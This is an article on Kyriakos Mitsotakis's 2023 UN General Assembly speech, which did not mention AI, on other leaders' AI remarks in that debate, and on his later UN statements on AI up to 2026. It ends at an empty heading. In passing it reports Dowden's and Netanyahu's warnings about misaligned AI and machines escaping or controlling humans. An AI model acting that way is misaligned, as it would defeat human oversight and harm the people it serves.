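# Kyriakos Mitsotakis's 2023 UN General Assembly speech and artificial intelligence

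## What Mitsotakis said at the United Nations in September 2023

Kyriakos Mitsotakis, the prime minister of Greece, addressed the United Nations General Assembly in New York on 21 September 2023. He did not mention artificial intelligence. He spent most of the speech on climate change and migration, then turned to Türkiye, Cyprus and Russia's war in Ukraine. His main proposal was an international alliance for climate adaptation, which means preparing for the effects of climate change rather than cutting emissions.

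Mitsotakis leads New Democracy, Greece's main centre-right party. He took office on 8 July 2019 and won re-election in June 2023, according to a speaker biography in the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Lyceum Project*, so he came to New York about three months into his second term. He spoke in the general debate, held each September, in which heads of state, heads of government and ministers take turns addressing the Assembly and seldom answer one another. His speech was on a Thursday afternoon, after Keith Rowley of Trinidad and Tobago and before Pushpa Kamal Dahal of Nepal.

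Three English texts of the speech have been published. The most authoritative is the verbatim record, the UN's official, lightly edited transcript of a meeting. The record for that afternoon, the United Nations' *General Assembly Seventy-eighth session 9th plenary meeting* (2023), is numbered A/78/PV.9, and the speech is on pages 28 to 31. Verbatim records give English speeches as delivered and all others in translation. Delegations can submit signed corrections, after which the UN reissues the document. The UN's general debate site has a separate text, Mitsotakis's *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis’ speech at the 78th UN General Assembly* (2023), and the Greek foreign ministry posted the speech under the same title on 22 September.

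The three versions differ only slightly. The UN's editors spelled out "COP28" as the full name of that year's climate conference and corrected a line about land "raised to ashes". The foreign ministry wrote "Turkey" where the UN has "Türkiye". AI appears in none of the three, nor in the Greek version that the Orthodoxia News Agency printed in *Κλιματική κρίση, μετανάστευση, Ελληνοτουρκικά, Ουκρανία* (2023).

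The United Nations (2023) also published a short summary of the speech. It does not mention AI either, but it is weaker evidence than the full texts. It changes "irregular migration" to "regular migration" and omits the passage on Ukraine, so it could also have left out a sentence on technology.

### The speech in order

Mitsotakis began with the session's theme, a call to speed up action towards peace, prosperity, progress and sustainability. He called it a laudable goal but doubted that it was enough. "Our words are never quite matched by our actions," he said, according to the UN record, and he added that the member nations seemed "not quite united enough". He saw this gap between words and actions most clearly in climate change and migration. Greece was then a candidate for a 2025–2026 seat on the Security Council, the UN's 15-member body for peace and security. He promised that, if elected,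 Greece would make both subjects central to its term, alongside international law and maritime security.

The longest part of the speech was about climate change. Mitsotakis said he had warned the Assembly a year earlier that, without cooperation between states, the devastating effects of climate change would soon become normal, and that this had now happened. His main example was that summer's fire in Evros, in north-eastern Greece, which he described as the largest ever recorded in the European Union. He said it burned for almost two weeks, killed 20 people, and destroyed an area larger than New York City while about 700 firefighters from across Europe tried to contain it.

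Storm Daniel struck ten days later. Mitsotakis said that Thessaly, in central Greece, had twice as much rain in one day as London gets in a year, and that the storm was Greece's worst in more than a century. Daniel then hit the Libyan coastal city of Derna, where he said tens of thousands had died. He acknowledged that the climate crisis was "not an alibi for everything", a concession that mattered in Greece, where his government was facing questions about its flood defences.

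Mitsotakis said that Greece had put hundreds of millions into mitigation and passed its first climate law, but that emission cuts work over the long term and the fires and floods had already arrived. He said the European Union was "spending peanuts" on adaptation and emergency relief, and that two of its funds were empty. He had made the same point more fully on CNN the day before. In the transcript, *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis’ interview on CNN, with journalist Richard Quest* (Prime Minister of Greece, 2023), he endorsed the trillions that Europe planned to spend on mitigation over the next decade and called the money for countries in the middle of a disaster "extremely, extremely limited".

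Earlier that week, Mitsotakis had written to the leaders of Croatia, Cyprus, France, Italy, Malta, Portugal, Slovenia and Spain, which together with Greece form the southern EUMed 9 group. He asked them to accept that the emergency justified acting outside the EU's long-term budget framework and state subsidy rules. He also wanted the nine countries to lead work on a properly funded strategic plan for the whole EU.

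For the rest of the world, he proposed a "global adaptation alliance", an idea he had already raised on CNN. It would be a forum for new thinking, cooperation and "access to new finance", and Greece would press for its inclusion at COP28, the climate conference in the United Arab Emirates later that year. He argued that Canada's fires that summer and Pakistan's floods the previous summer posed the same problem as the fires and floods in Greece.

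Mitsotakis named no members, budget or contributors for the proposal, although who would pay was an important question at the meeting. Russ Kun, the president of Nauru, had opened the same meeting by complaining that the goal of $100 billion a year in climate finance remained unmet and that the money had been distributed unfairly. Mitsotakis told the Assembly that this was "no longer a crisis of the poorest or of the global South". That is a fair description of the summer of 2023, but it also made a member of the European Union a candidate for help alongside much poorer states.

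The second great challenge he named was migration. He said Greece had sheltered hundreds of thousands of refugees and asylum seekers over the past decade, and its coastguard had saved tens of thousands of lives at sea. He called the country's policy "tough but fair". It aimed to prevent departures, break up smuggling networks, freeze their assets and send more people back, while speeding up asylum decisions and offering legal routes into the country, including labour agreements with Egypt and Bangladesh. He also wanted investment in the countries that people leave, since "no one wants to leave their homes" to look for work thousands of miles away.

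Mitsotakis was conciliatory toward Türkiye. He had met President Erdoğan the day before, and he told the Assembly that relations had improved in recent months. The main dispute was still over where each country's maritime zones end in the Aegean and the eastern Mediterranean. He said the two countries could settle it under international law, in particular the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

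He was less conciliatory about Cyprus, which he described as a case of illegal invasion and occupation. He backed a single state, organised as a federation of two zones and two communities. He had been blunter at a lunch with Greek Americans on 20 September. According to the Prime Minister of Greece's *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis’ address during lunch with representatives* (2023), he called any discussion of a two-state solution "simply not acceptable" and said he had told Erdoğan so that day.

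Mitsotakis then turned to Ukraine, the last of what he called "the three most important concerns we share today as a global community", along with climate and migration. He said Russia was betting that Ukraine's supporters would lose their resolve, and that they would not. He pointed to the summit of Balkan leaders he had hosted in Athens on 21 August with President Zelenskyy.

He closed by saying that Greece was a mid-sized country doing its best, and that it was time for "the really big players to step up to the plate and deliver". He did not name them, but on CNN the previous day he had remarked that of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only the United States had sent its head of state.

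### Technology, democracy and jobs in the text

Mitsotakis also did not mention machines, algorithms or fabricated videos, any of which could convey a warning about AI without using the term. Several phrases in the speech might still look like part of such a warning if quoted out of context.

The phrase in the speech most likely to be read as a reference to artificial intelligence, "the threat to our democratic way of life", referred to Russian aggression. It comes in Mitsotakis's closing lines, just after he had spoken about Russia's war, in a sentence that lists his three concerns in order: climate change, migration and this threat. In the passage on Ukraine, he had said that to abandon the country would be to abandon the principles of peace, democracy and international law.

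Mitsotakis discussed jobs only in relation to migration and said nothing about machines replacing workers. He raised nearly the opposite concern, that Greece's growing economy had vacancies to fill, and said Greece wanted to fill them on its own terms and not on "those set by the criminal gangs". He also spoke of creating jobs in the countries that migrants leave.

Mitsotakis did not bring up false information, though Kun of Nauru had warned that afternoon about misinformation on vaccines in the mainstream and social media. Mitsotakis came closest when he called for making the public more aware of the dangers of smuggling routes.

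The international rules Mitsotakis invoked already existed. He cited the law of the sea for the dispute with Türkiye, the UN Charter and Security Council resolutions for Cyprus, and, for migration, agreements between states that governments had failed to carry out. He proposed no new rules for any technology. He named climate change and migration as "shared challenges" with Türkiye. The only earlier warning he reminded the Assembly of was his 2022 warning about the climate.

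The speech mentions technology only as a tool. The passage nearest to AI concerns the adaptation alliance, which Mitsotakis said could help countries invest in "sharing new technology for advanced forecasting and modelling" to predict "where the floods are coming from and where the fires are going". A forecaster might well use AI for that, but Mitsotakis did not make the connection until two months later, at an event for Google's 15 years in Greece. The Prime Minister of Greece's *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis’ conversation with Yossi Matias* (2023) records that he was asked there about his vision for AI. The newspaper Naftemporiki reported that he named climate change, health and education as the areas where AI could clearly benefit society, and that under climate change he spoke of faster and more accurate prediction of extreme weather. It would be a mistake to read this November remark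 back into the September speech, and the remark expressed a hope about AI rather than a warning.

His most detailed example was the 112 emergency number, which the Greek authorities use for early warnings. It did not exist during the wildfires of 2018, when a seaside town burned down and more than 100 people died. In the summer of 2023, he said, it "played a huge part in minimizing the loss of life". He gave no estimate of the lives saved, but he wondered what such a number might have done in Maui or in Libya. This cheap, simple tool, already in use, was an example of the "technological adaptation" he wanted from the world.

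The speech's remaining mentions of technology are brief. Mitsotakis called for stronger border controls and surveillance to catch smugglers, "through the use of advanced technology, intelligence-sharing and cooperation among border control agencies". He recommended this technology without specifying what kind, though critics of AI have raised many concerns about border surveillance. He listed "the green and digital transition", along with roads, schools and health care, among the investments that could reduce poverty in the countries that migrants leave. He also spoke of partnerships with multinational companies on green technology.

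Mitsotakis chose not to mention AI in 2023, though other leaders warned about it in the same debate. A year later, in *PM Kyriakos Mitsotakis addresses the 79th Session of the UN General Assembly*, Mitsotakis (2024) listed AI's "unchecked rise" among the world's challenges.

### What the press reported

Greek news outlets covered the speech as one about the climate. Naftemporiki (2023) led with the proposal for a global alliance and the request for an organised European plan. Proto Thema's *PM Mitsotakis calls for a “global alliance” to fight climate change* had the same focus. Both outlets were slightly imprecise, because an alliance "to fight climate change" sounds like a pact to cut emissions, whereas Mitsotakis was complaining that emission cuts had crowded out preparation for disasters.

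The article in Greek Reporter, an English-language outlet for the diaspora, opened with the danger of the climate crisis and the world's failure to address it, then covered Türkiye and Cyprus. Keep Talking Greece's *Greek PM calls UN members on “global cooperation” against Climate Change* (2023) mentioned both climate and migration in its first sentence. The Orthodoxia News Agency's Greek-language headline listed the climate crisis, migration, Greek-Turkish relations and Ukraine as the speech's four main themes.

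None of the five reports mentions AI, and none includes another leader's response to the speech or the proposed alliance.

### His other appearances that month

No remark by Mitsotakis on AI has surfaced from September 2023, whether from New York, Thessaloniki or the Athens Democracy Forum, a yearly conference in the Greek capital, though he had many chances to make one.

On 16 September, Mitsotakis spoke at the Thessaloniki International Fair, an important event in Greek politics. Fires and floods had displaced the usual programme, and Proto Thema's *87th TIF* (2023) listed his subjects as civil protection, reforms, public safety and a green tax. According to AMNA's *PM Mitsotakis rules out reshuffle during press conference*, he also discussed flood defences in Thessaly and ruled out a cabinet reshuffle at his press conference there.

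The Greek Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Deputy Foreign Minister Kostas Fragogiannis concludes his visit to New York* (2023) records that a deputy minister stood in for Mitsotakis at the UN's summit on sustainable development on 18 and 19 September. Mitsotakis's own engagements in New York began to get wide news coverage on 20 September. On CNN he talked to Quest about Türkiye, the climate and tourism, and said he would be "talking a lot about migration" the next day. At the lunch with Greek Americans he covered Cyprus, Storm Daniel, Greece's return to an investment-grade credit rating and the right of Greeks abroad to vote from where they live.

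On the day of the speech, he met investors and then NATO Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg. He and Stoltenberg discussed Ukraine and the eastern Mediterranean, according to the Prime Minister of Greece's *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis’ meetings with NATO Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg* (2023). He discussed investment and cleaner shipping with President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea, according to Greek Reporter. He also gave Bloomberg an interview about the economy, climate adaptation and energy. OT (2023) dated the interview to that Thursday, and Hellas Journal (2023) to the Friday.

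The CNN transcript covers the whole interview, so it shows whether Mitsotakis mentioned AI there. Only extracts and summaries are available for the lunch, the Bloomberg interview and the private meetings, so he could have mentioned AI briefly without anyone reporting it. A substantial comment would probably have appeared in at least one account.

His first reported move on AI after the speech came exactly four weeks later, on 19 October, when his office announced an advisory committee of AI experts under the prime minister. Greek Reporter (2023) quoted the office's reason, the "geometric progress" of the technology. The committee would advise on how Greece could benefit from AI and, according to the government statement quoted in Naftemporiki's *Greece sets up High Level Advisory Committee for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, on protection against inequalities and "the dangers involved".

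## Which leaders warned about AI in the same debate

Pushpa Kamal Dahal, the prime minister of Nepal, spoke immediately after Mitsotakis and devoted two sentences to artificial intelligence. He said the vacuum in the international governance of cyberspace and AI "demands multilateral regulation", according to the verbatim record, the UN General Assembly's *9th plenary meeting* (2023). He also mentioned AI's "potential dual uses", a phrase diplomats use for technology with both civilian and military uses, and called for urgent talks on preventing misuse. The passage came between an appeal to abolish weapons of mass destruction and a call for a treaty against terrorism, so he evidently saw AI as a security problem. He gave no example of misuse and did not say which body should write the rules.

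Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, mentioned AI later that afternoon while warning about populists. He said they want people to believe that denying problems makes them disappear, and his examples included climate change and "disruptive technologies like artificial intelligence".

The UN Security Council debated AI in July 2023, under Britain's presidency, before leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. James Cleverly, then the British foreign secretary, said AI could either strengthen or upset strategic stability, and asked who would answer for lethal decisions on the battlefield, according to a UN summary. By 22 September, the day after Mitsotakis spoke, AI was prominent enough for the UN's press office to lead its account of the general debate with it, in *Weighing Benefits, Risks of Digital Revolution, Speakers in General Assembly Urge Action*.

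The post *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI* collects what about 25 speakers said on the subject that week. It appeared on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, and relies on its author's own transcripts, which carry less weight than the UN's records. It also misses some passing mentions, such as one by President Stevo Pendarovski of North Macedonia. Even so, 25 is a small share of the UN's 193 member states, and Mitsotakis was one of many leaders who did not mention AI. President Lula da Silva of Brazil, who opened the general debate, spoke of misinformation, cybercrime and the threat that digital platforms pose to labour laws without naming AI.

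### Guterres and Biden on 19 September

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, presented his annual report just before the general debate began. He recalled that only two other leaders had used the term "artificial intelligence" when he brought it up in 2017. He said it was now "on everyone's lips" (UN General Assembly, *4th plenary meeting*, 2023).

In his most quoted line, he said that generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, held much promise but might lead the world "into more danger than we can control". He said AI was already spreading and amplifying hate speech, disinformation and conspiracy theories on social media, which undermined democracy and fuelled violence offline. He added that online surveillance and data harvesting were making large-scale human rights abuses possible. He also worried that countries' diverging AI strategies could help to break up the single,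 open internet, and he asked for new rules on weapons that operate without human control.

Guterres proposed a "global digital compact", an agreement among governments, companies and civil society on how to limit the risks of digital technology and share its benefits. He also reported that some people wanted a new global body for AI, and listed three existing organisations as possible models. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, the International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards for air travel, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reviews scientific evidence for governments but has no power to regulate. Guterres left the decision to member states and promised to appoint an advisory body on AI within the month, with recommendations due by the end of the year.

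President Joe Biden spent one paragraph of a long speech on AI. He saw "enormous potential and enormous peril" in it, and feared that it would become a weapon of oppression and that it would end up governing people. His most specific aim was to make sure that AI systems are safe before the public gets them, which would make developers responsible for showing that they are. Biden said he would pursue this through the UN and other international bodies, and directly with other leaders, including America's competitors. He did not ask for a treaty or a new institution.

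### Netanyahu and Dowden on 22 September

Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, spoke mainly about Iran and the prospect of peace with Saudi Arabia. According to the United Nations summary, he also told nations to address the dangers of AI quickly and together so that a promised utopia would not become a dystopia.

In the much fuller transcript in *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI*, Netanyahu called the rise of AI perhaps the most consequential development of the age and said the world might have only a few years to adapt. He expected AI to disrupt democracy, manipulate minds, destroy jobs, spread crime and expose the systems of modern life to hackers. He found AI-driven wars more disturbing, and saw a still greater threat that "self-taught machines could eventually control humans".

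As a remedy, he said the leading nations should cooperate despite their rivalry, but he suggested no forum or rule for them to agree on. He also predicted that a handful of countries, including Israel, would lead the development of AI, and he spent a good part of the passage on what they might achieve, from longer lives to the end of scarcity.

Oliver Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister, made AI his main subject. He began with climate change, the UN's development goals, migration and Ukraine, which he called "the issues of the moment". Mitsotakis had spoken about three of the four the day before. Dowden then turned to AI, which he considered the biggest transformation the world has known.

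The official text, *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden's speech to the UN General Assembly* (Dowden, 2023), lists dangers that were already visible, including teenagers hacking bank details, criminals fooling voters with bots and deepfakes (fabricated but realistic recordings or images), and states suppressing their own people. Dowden was more concerned about future systems that would act on their own and exceed human understanding. He sorted their main risks into misuse, accidents and "misalignment with human objectives", meaning that a system pursues something other than what people intended. He also spoke of AI helping people plan biological or cyber attacks, and of humans losing control of the machines altogether.

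Some experts had urged a halt to AI development earlier that year. Dowden did not want one, and he thought competition between companies and countries made it impossible. He therefore wanted governments to develop safeguards alongside the technology instead of regulating it afterwards. He also wanted them to be able to test AI models themselves, because companies "must not mark their own homework". Britain had set up a taskforce to do such testing and would host a summit on AI safety in November. He expected governments to need such meetings more than once a year.

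He called this approach "a new form of multilateralism" because it would have to include technology companies, which now have as much influence as some countries. He told the whole Assembly that only joint action could make AI safe for everyone, which is in some tension with his plan to work with "like-minded allies" and his emphasis on building testing capacity in liberal democracies.

Brief accounts of Dowden's speech can mislead. The overview in the UN's press summary introduced him "on a positive note" and quoted his hope that AI could improve or even solve every problem discussed that week. UN News (2023) reflected the balance of the full text more closely by reporting both that hope and his warnings about cyberattacks, deepfakes and loss of control.

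### Democracy, jobs and weapons

On 20 September, Giorgia Meloni, the prime minister of Italy, made the most developed argument about jobs. According to the transcript in *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI*, she said that machines used to replace physical labour, which freed people for intellectual and organisational work, but that AI now threatened to replace the intellect too. She feared that more and more people would become unnecessary while power and wealth became concentrated among a few. Meloni wanted global mechanisms to keep the technology within ethical limits, and said Italy would make AI central to its 2024 presidency of the G7, a group of large advanced economies.

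Robert Abela of Malta thought such fears were exaggerated. He complained about headlines about machines taking over and making human effort obsolete, and preferred to talk about his government's six pilot projects, in areas from health care to traffic management. The LessWrong post describes Malta's attitude as "completely dismissive", which is unfair, because the UN's summary reports that Abela called for global action and closer international cooperation on AI. He was less worried than Meloni but agreed with her that governments need to act together.

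Several leaders connected AI with false information. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said democracy could not survive if people no longer shared the same facts, and she asked for a regulatory framework to ensure that generative AI served good purposes. Iceland's foreign minister, Thórdís Gylfadóttir, argued that freedom of expression belongs to human beings and does not protect bots that spread lies. This distinction allows a government to act against automated propaganda without restricting what citizens say.

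Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, warned that weapons that can be deployed and triggered almost instantly leave leaders much less time to decide, making an unintended conflict more likely. Mutual fear had restrained the nuclear powers during the Cold War, but even then there were several close calls. Gaston Browne of Antigua and Barbuda feared that organised criminals would obtain autonomous weapons. According to the United Nations, Browne wanted a legally binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons by 2026, one of the few proposals that week with a deadline.

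### Comparisons with climate change

Guterres came closest to putting AI on a level with climate change. Early in his speech he spoke of existential threats "from the climate crisis to disruptive technologies", but he later called the overheating planet the most immediate threat to the future and gave it far more time. Biden called only the climate crisis existential. Prince Albert II of Monaco counted AI among the existential threats, according to the transcript in *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI*. Dowden quoted a statement by AI experts that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but did not list climate change.

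Other remarks presented AI as helpful. Dowden hoped it would deliver the energy efficiency needed to beat climate change, and Sweden's foreign minister, Tobias Billström, said new technologies could speed up work on the climate and global health. These remarks are closer to Mitsotakis's wish for better flood and fire forecasts, although he did not mention AI when he expressed it.

Mottley said AI was not an immediate concern for many countries because the drama around the climate was "taking out all of the oxygen". Her remark fits Mitsotakis's speech, which he gave only weeks after the Evros fire and Storm Daniel. It may explain why he left AI out, but that is an inference.

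### Who should write the rules

Most of these speakers wanted some form of international rules for AI, but they differed on where the rules should come from. Spain hoped to host the headquarters of a future international AI agency, and the Holy See supported an international organisation that would share knowledge for peaceful uses, according to *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI*. President Yoon of South Korea planned a forum in support of a new organisation under the UN. China wanted the UN to be the main channel for agreeing on standards, with full respect for each country's own practices, which would leave governments considerable freedom at home. Dowden preferred to start with a summit in Britain and with smaller groups such as the G7.

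Guterres announced the members of his advisory body on 26 October 2023, about a month later than he had promised. The body could only make recommendations. It published an interim report that December and its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The final report's recommendations included an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue between governments. Member states committed to both on 22 September 2024, when they adopted the Global Digital Compact that Guterres had called for a year earlier.

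The General Assembly set up the two bodies on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 seats for experts, who serve in a personal capacity. They assess the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects and summarise it in a yearly report. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The resolution scheduled it for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

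The scientific panel and the dialogue deal only with non-military uses of AI, so they do not cover the weapons that worried Balakrishnan and Browne. Of the three models Guterres listed in 2023, the panel most resembles the one for climate change. It can tell governments what the evidence shows, but neither body can impose the multilateral regulation that Dahal asked for.

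## What Mitsotakis said about AI at the UN from 2024 to 2026

Mitsotakis spoke about artificial intelligence at the United Nations in September 2024, after leaving it out of his 2023 speech, and returned to it in 2025 and 2026. His concerns in the General Assembly were mostly disinformation, the power of technology companies and harm to children, while in the Security Council, where he devoted a 2025 speech to AI, he talked about war.

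### September 2024

The Summit of the Future, held just before that year's general debate, produced the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on international cooperation, and the Global Digital Compact. Mitsotakis did not mention AI in his speech there, *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis’ address at the UN Summit of the Future*. He spoke briefly about trust in international institutions and welcomed the pact's paragraphs on maritime security and the protection of culture. He warned of "the next true global crisis", which he thought governments could still prevent, but the only specific threat he named was climate change.

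He said much more about AI in the general debate on 26 September. In the text published by the United Nations (2024), AI and digital technology take up more than a quarter of the speech, nearly all of it at the end, after Gaza, Ukraine, Türkiye, Cyprus and the Western Balkans. A little over half of that passage is about AI, and the rest is about children and social media.

Mitsotakis first mentioned AI near the beginning, in a list of challenges that he said "jeopardize our present and our future": escalating conflicts, geopolitical division, the climate crisis, mass migration, rising inequality and "even the unchecked rise of Artificial Intelligence". He grouped AI with the climate crisis as a danger, but did not rank the two or say that they were equally serious. The word "even" suggests that he thought AI was the less obvious entry. He objected to AI growing without controls, and he then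 said that all these challenges held opportunities.

Mitsotakis later compared the institutions for dealing with AI and climate change. He said governments meet regularly to discuss what each will contribute to solving the climate problem, but had no such framework for AI. The European Union was trying to fill the gap but could not do it alone. He said the world may "eventually" need a "COP for AI", modelled on the yearly UN climate conferences, with the big technology companies taking part alongside governments.

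The suggestion was tentative. It was also fairly modest, because governments at the climate conferences negotiate over pledges that they largely set for themselves. A year earlier, Mitsotakis had told the Assembly that words on such problems were never quite matched by actions, and he now gave no reason to expect a conference on AI to do better. He also slightly overstated the gap, because the Global Digital Compact, which he mentioned in the same passage, already provided for a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. He praised the final report of Guterres's advisory body as well.

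Mitsotakis was enthusiastic about AI, which he expected to change the world more than the personal computer, the mobile phone or the web had. He thought it could help with science, medicine, climate change and running public services. But he said it could also do "extraordinary harm". In the hands of "malign actors" it might become "a weapon of control", and people were already using it to make increasingly convincing deepfakes and spread false information. He gave no example from an election or a war.

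Mitsotakis criticized the companies more harshly, saying that a few of them had more economic power than most of the countries in the hall and that the people driving the technology "are not accountable". In 2023, Oliver Dowden had also cited the companies' influence as a reason to bring them into the negotiations. Mitsotakis wanted them there too, but he treated their power as an imbalance that governments had to correct.

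He did not discuss jobs. Democracy was one of the three principles he announced for Greece's term on the Security Council, but he never said that AI threatened it, though a listener could easily infer this from his remarks on disinformation and unaccountable companies.

Mitsotakis was most heated when he spoke about children. He said that campaigners had needed more than 25 years to get seat belts into cars, although all the evidence showed that belts saved lives, and that governments were now repeating the mistake with social media. He argued that AI keeps improving the algorithms that hold children online for as long as possible so that companies can make money. He cited "countless studies" linking heavy use to depression, isolation, poor sleep and addiction. He also said that children's brains "are being rewired", which the studies, as he described them, do not establish. Unhappy teenagers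 may also spend more time online, so a link between heavy use and depression does not show which causes which, whereas the effect of a seat belt is much easier to measure.

He proposed more concrete remedies here than for AI in general. He applauded Australia's plan for a minimum age on social media, with age checks that children cannot get around. Greece had banned phones in schools that year. He threatened "harsher regulatory responses" if companies did not put safety before profit. He thought digital technology should have to meet health and safety rules like any other industry.

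Little of this reached the headlines. Proto Thema's *Mitsotakis at the UN General Assembly* (2024) led with the dispute with Türkiye over maritime zones. Its subheading mentioned a message to North Macedonia about respecting the Prespa Agreement, which settled the dispute over that country's name in 2018.

### The Security Council debate of 24 September 2025

Greece began its two-year term on the Security Council in January 2025. Mitsotakis had announced six priorities for the term, including maritime security, climate and children in armed conflict, but not AI. In April 2025 Greece nonetheless joined France and South Korea in organising an Arria-formula meeting on AI. Arria-formula meetings are informal discussions at which Council members take no decisions.

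South Korea held the Council's presidency that September and called a high-level debate on AI and international peace and security. In *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis’ speech at the event*, Mitsotakis said the debate built on the April meeting. The speech was about 600 words long and was entirely about AI.

He called AI a general-purpose capability that could "both empower and destabilise". He said it could strengthen peacekeeping, improve early warning and speed up humanitarian relief, but could also fuel disinformation, amplify cyberattacks and "lower the threshold for escalation and conflict". The last risk is the most serious for the Council, because a crisis could turn into fighting more easily. Mitsotakis did not explain how this would happen, but Singapore's foreign minister had suggested one cause in 2023, the loss of time to think.

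Mitsotakis wanted governments to build new international mechanisms for AI, as earlier generations had done for nuclear energy, nuclear weapons and arms control. He said this would take cooperation, transparency and a renewed commitment to the UN Charter. He credited work already under way, including two summits on the responsible military use of AI, an American political declaration on the same subject and the AI summit in Paris earlier that year. He called the secretary-general's first report on military AI, published a few weeks before, a milestone.

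None of these initiatives legally binds a government. The nuclear system he cited as a precedent includes binding treaties and an agency that sends inspectors, but he did not say whether he wanted anything similar for AI. Nuclear inspectors can count reactors and weigh uranium, but a similar system would be hard to set up for AI because anyone who has a model's files can copy them.

His other recommendation was to invest in AI for defence. "Malign actors are racing ahead", he said, so countries that wanted to protect their citizens and deter attacks had to do the same "responsibly", within international law and with human oversight. He said this was not a call for a new arms race, but arms races usually proceed on this reasoning, and a rival government can make the same argument just as sincerely. Only his two conditions could distinguish his proposal from an arms race, and he did not define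 human oversight, which could mean that a person approves every strike or only that someone reviews the system's performance afterwards. Unlike Gaston Browne of Antigua and Barbuda in 2023, he did not propose banning or limiting any particular weapon.

Greece's mission to the UN and the prime minister's website published slightly different texts of Mitsotakis's Security Council speech. In the mission's version, *Security Council High-Level Open Debate*, Mitsotakis (2025) accused malign actors of developing "military AI capabilities" and called for investment in "defensive" applications. The website's version, which includes the asides and small slips of live speech, omits "military" and has "defence" instead of "defensive". The second difference matters more because defence ministries also buy weapons for attack, so "defence" applications could include offensive ones.

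Near the end, Mitsotakis said that choices about AI would "redefine the balance of power" and determine whether technology became a force for progress or peril. He did not name any countries that would gain or lose power. He then called on the Security Council to "rise to govern the age of AI", as it had risen to the challenges of nuclear weapons and peacekeeping.

That is a lot to ask of the Security Council, which he had described a year earlier as "the relic of a world that no longer exists". The United States and China are home to the leading AI companies, and each can veto any substantive Council decision. Still, the Council was a sensible place to raise military uses of AI, which the UN's new scientific panel and dialogue do not cover.

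Apart from the brief mention of disinformation, he did not repeat the concerns of his 2024 speech, including children and the power of technology companies. He again said nothing about jobs or a threat to democracy. Proto Thema published a separate article on the speech, with his remark about the balance of power near the top.

### The General Assembly speech of 26 September 2025

Two days later Mitsotakis addressed the Assembly and again ended with technology, in a passage that took up nearly a fifth of the speech. In *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis’ speech at the 80th Session*, he said he had also addressed the topic in 2024, when he had praised AI's promise and "warned of the danger it breeds". Earlier in the speech he had named climate change, migration and "the advent of artificial intelligence" as global challenges that were multiplying while respect for international rules weakened.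 He again listed AI and climate change together without weighing them against each other.

He now said that teachers and pupils in Greece would soon work with AI teaching assistants, and that digital screening and predictive diagnostics were making health care easier to access. He also said that AI was helping Greece detect wildfires at their earliest stages. In 2023 he had asked for better forecasting of fires and floods without mentioning AI.

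He listed more dangers than in 2024. Without safeguards and in the wrong hands, he said, AI could harm children's mental health, swamp public debate with false information, bring "massive displacements in the job market" and leave a few multinationals with enormous power. The warning about jobs was new but only a clause long. He did not say which workers were at risk or what governments should do for them, and Giorgia Meloni had given the subject far more thought two years earlier. He described democracy as something Ukraine was fighting for and did not link it to AI.

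Mitsotakis welcomed the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue as the foundations of "a global architecture" for AI. He did not repeat his idea of a COP for AI. The dialogue partly fulfils that idea because companies can take part, but it has no power over them.

He called protecting children's mental health "the most urgent task" and said the scientific evidence was "damning". He described social media as a huge unsupervised experiment on young people's brains, and its endless scrolling as addictive by design. Greece had launched KidsWallet, a government-backed app that lets parents control their children's phones and platforms check their users' ages.

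He also promoted a Greek proposal for a "pan-European Digital Age of Majority", a common minimum age for access to digital platforms. He said 13 of the EU's 27 member states supported it and that the European Commission was examining it. He did not specify the age in the speech or say whether parents could make exceptions.

Most of the harms he described to children come from social media feeds, where AI selects what they see. But he also said parents had told him they did not want their children to share "intimate thoughts and feelings with an AI chatbot". A minimum age for platforms might not cover chatbots, since they need not be part of a social network, and he did not address this.

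To Vima (2025) opened its report with Cyprus, Türkiye and other long-standing Greek foreign policy concerns. It quoted Mitsotakis's list of global challenges and covered the closing passage in one sentence, which mentioned AI and the effect of social media on young people. The United Nations summary gave more detail, including his warning that AI without safeguards could become extremely dangerous and his demand that platforms stop profiting at the expense of children's mental health.

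### September 2026

Mitsotakis addressed the Assembly again on the night of 24 September 2026 (25 September in Athens). A few hours earlier, the Greek news site Iefimerida (2026) had reported that AI would be one of the main points of the speech, along with Greek-Turkish relations and Cyprus.

According to Sofokleousin (2026), Mitsotakis called for stronger multilateral cooperation, greater respect for international law and stricter regulation of AI. LiFO (2026) also reported a demand for strict regulation, and Cretalive (2026) described his remarks as a warning about uncontrolled AI. These accounts are good evidence that he wanted tougher rules, but they are too general to show which systems he had in mind, who would regulate them or what the penalties would be. None of the outlets tied the demand to jobs, democracy or false information in their headlines or opening lines.

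AI again competed for attention with Greece's usual foreign policy concerns. Sofokleousin described maritime security as a central theme of the speech. Enikos (2026) mentioned AI regulation last in its introduction, after Türkiye, Israel, Cyprus, energy and the economy, and left it out of its three key points.

Mitsotakis gave some of his reasoning in his weekly review, posted on Sunday 27 September. He wrote that he had met people in San Francisco who were at the forefront of AI, and he drew a lesson from nuclear energy, as he had in the Security Council. News 24/7 (2026) quoted him as saying that humanity had understood then that it needed not only knowledge of how a technology works but also rules, institutions, oversight and international cooperation to manage the possibilities and the dangers. The post was addressed to the Greek public, so it is not evidence of what he asked of the Assembly.

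### Gerapetritis's proposals and the October presidency

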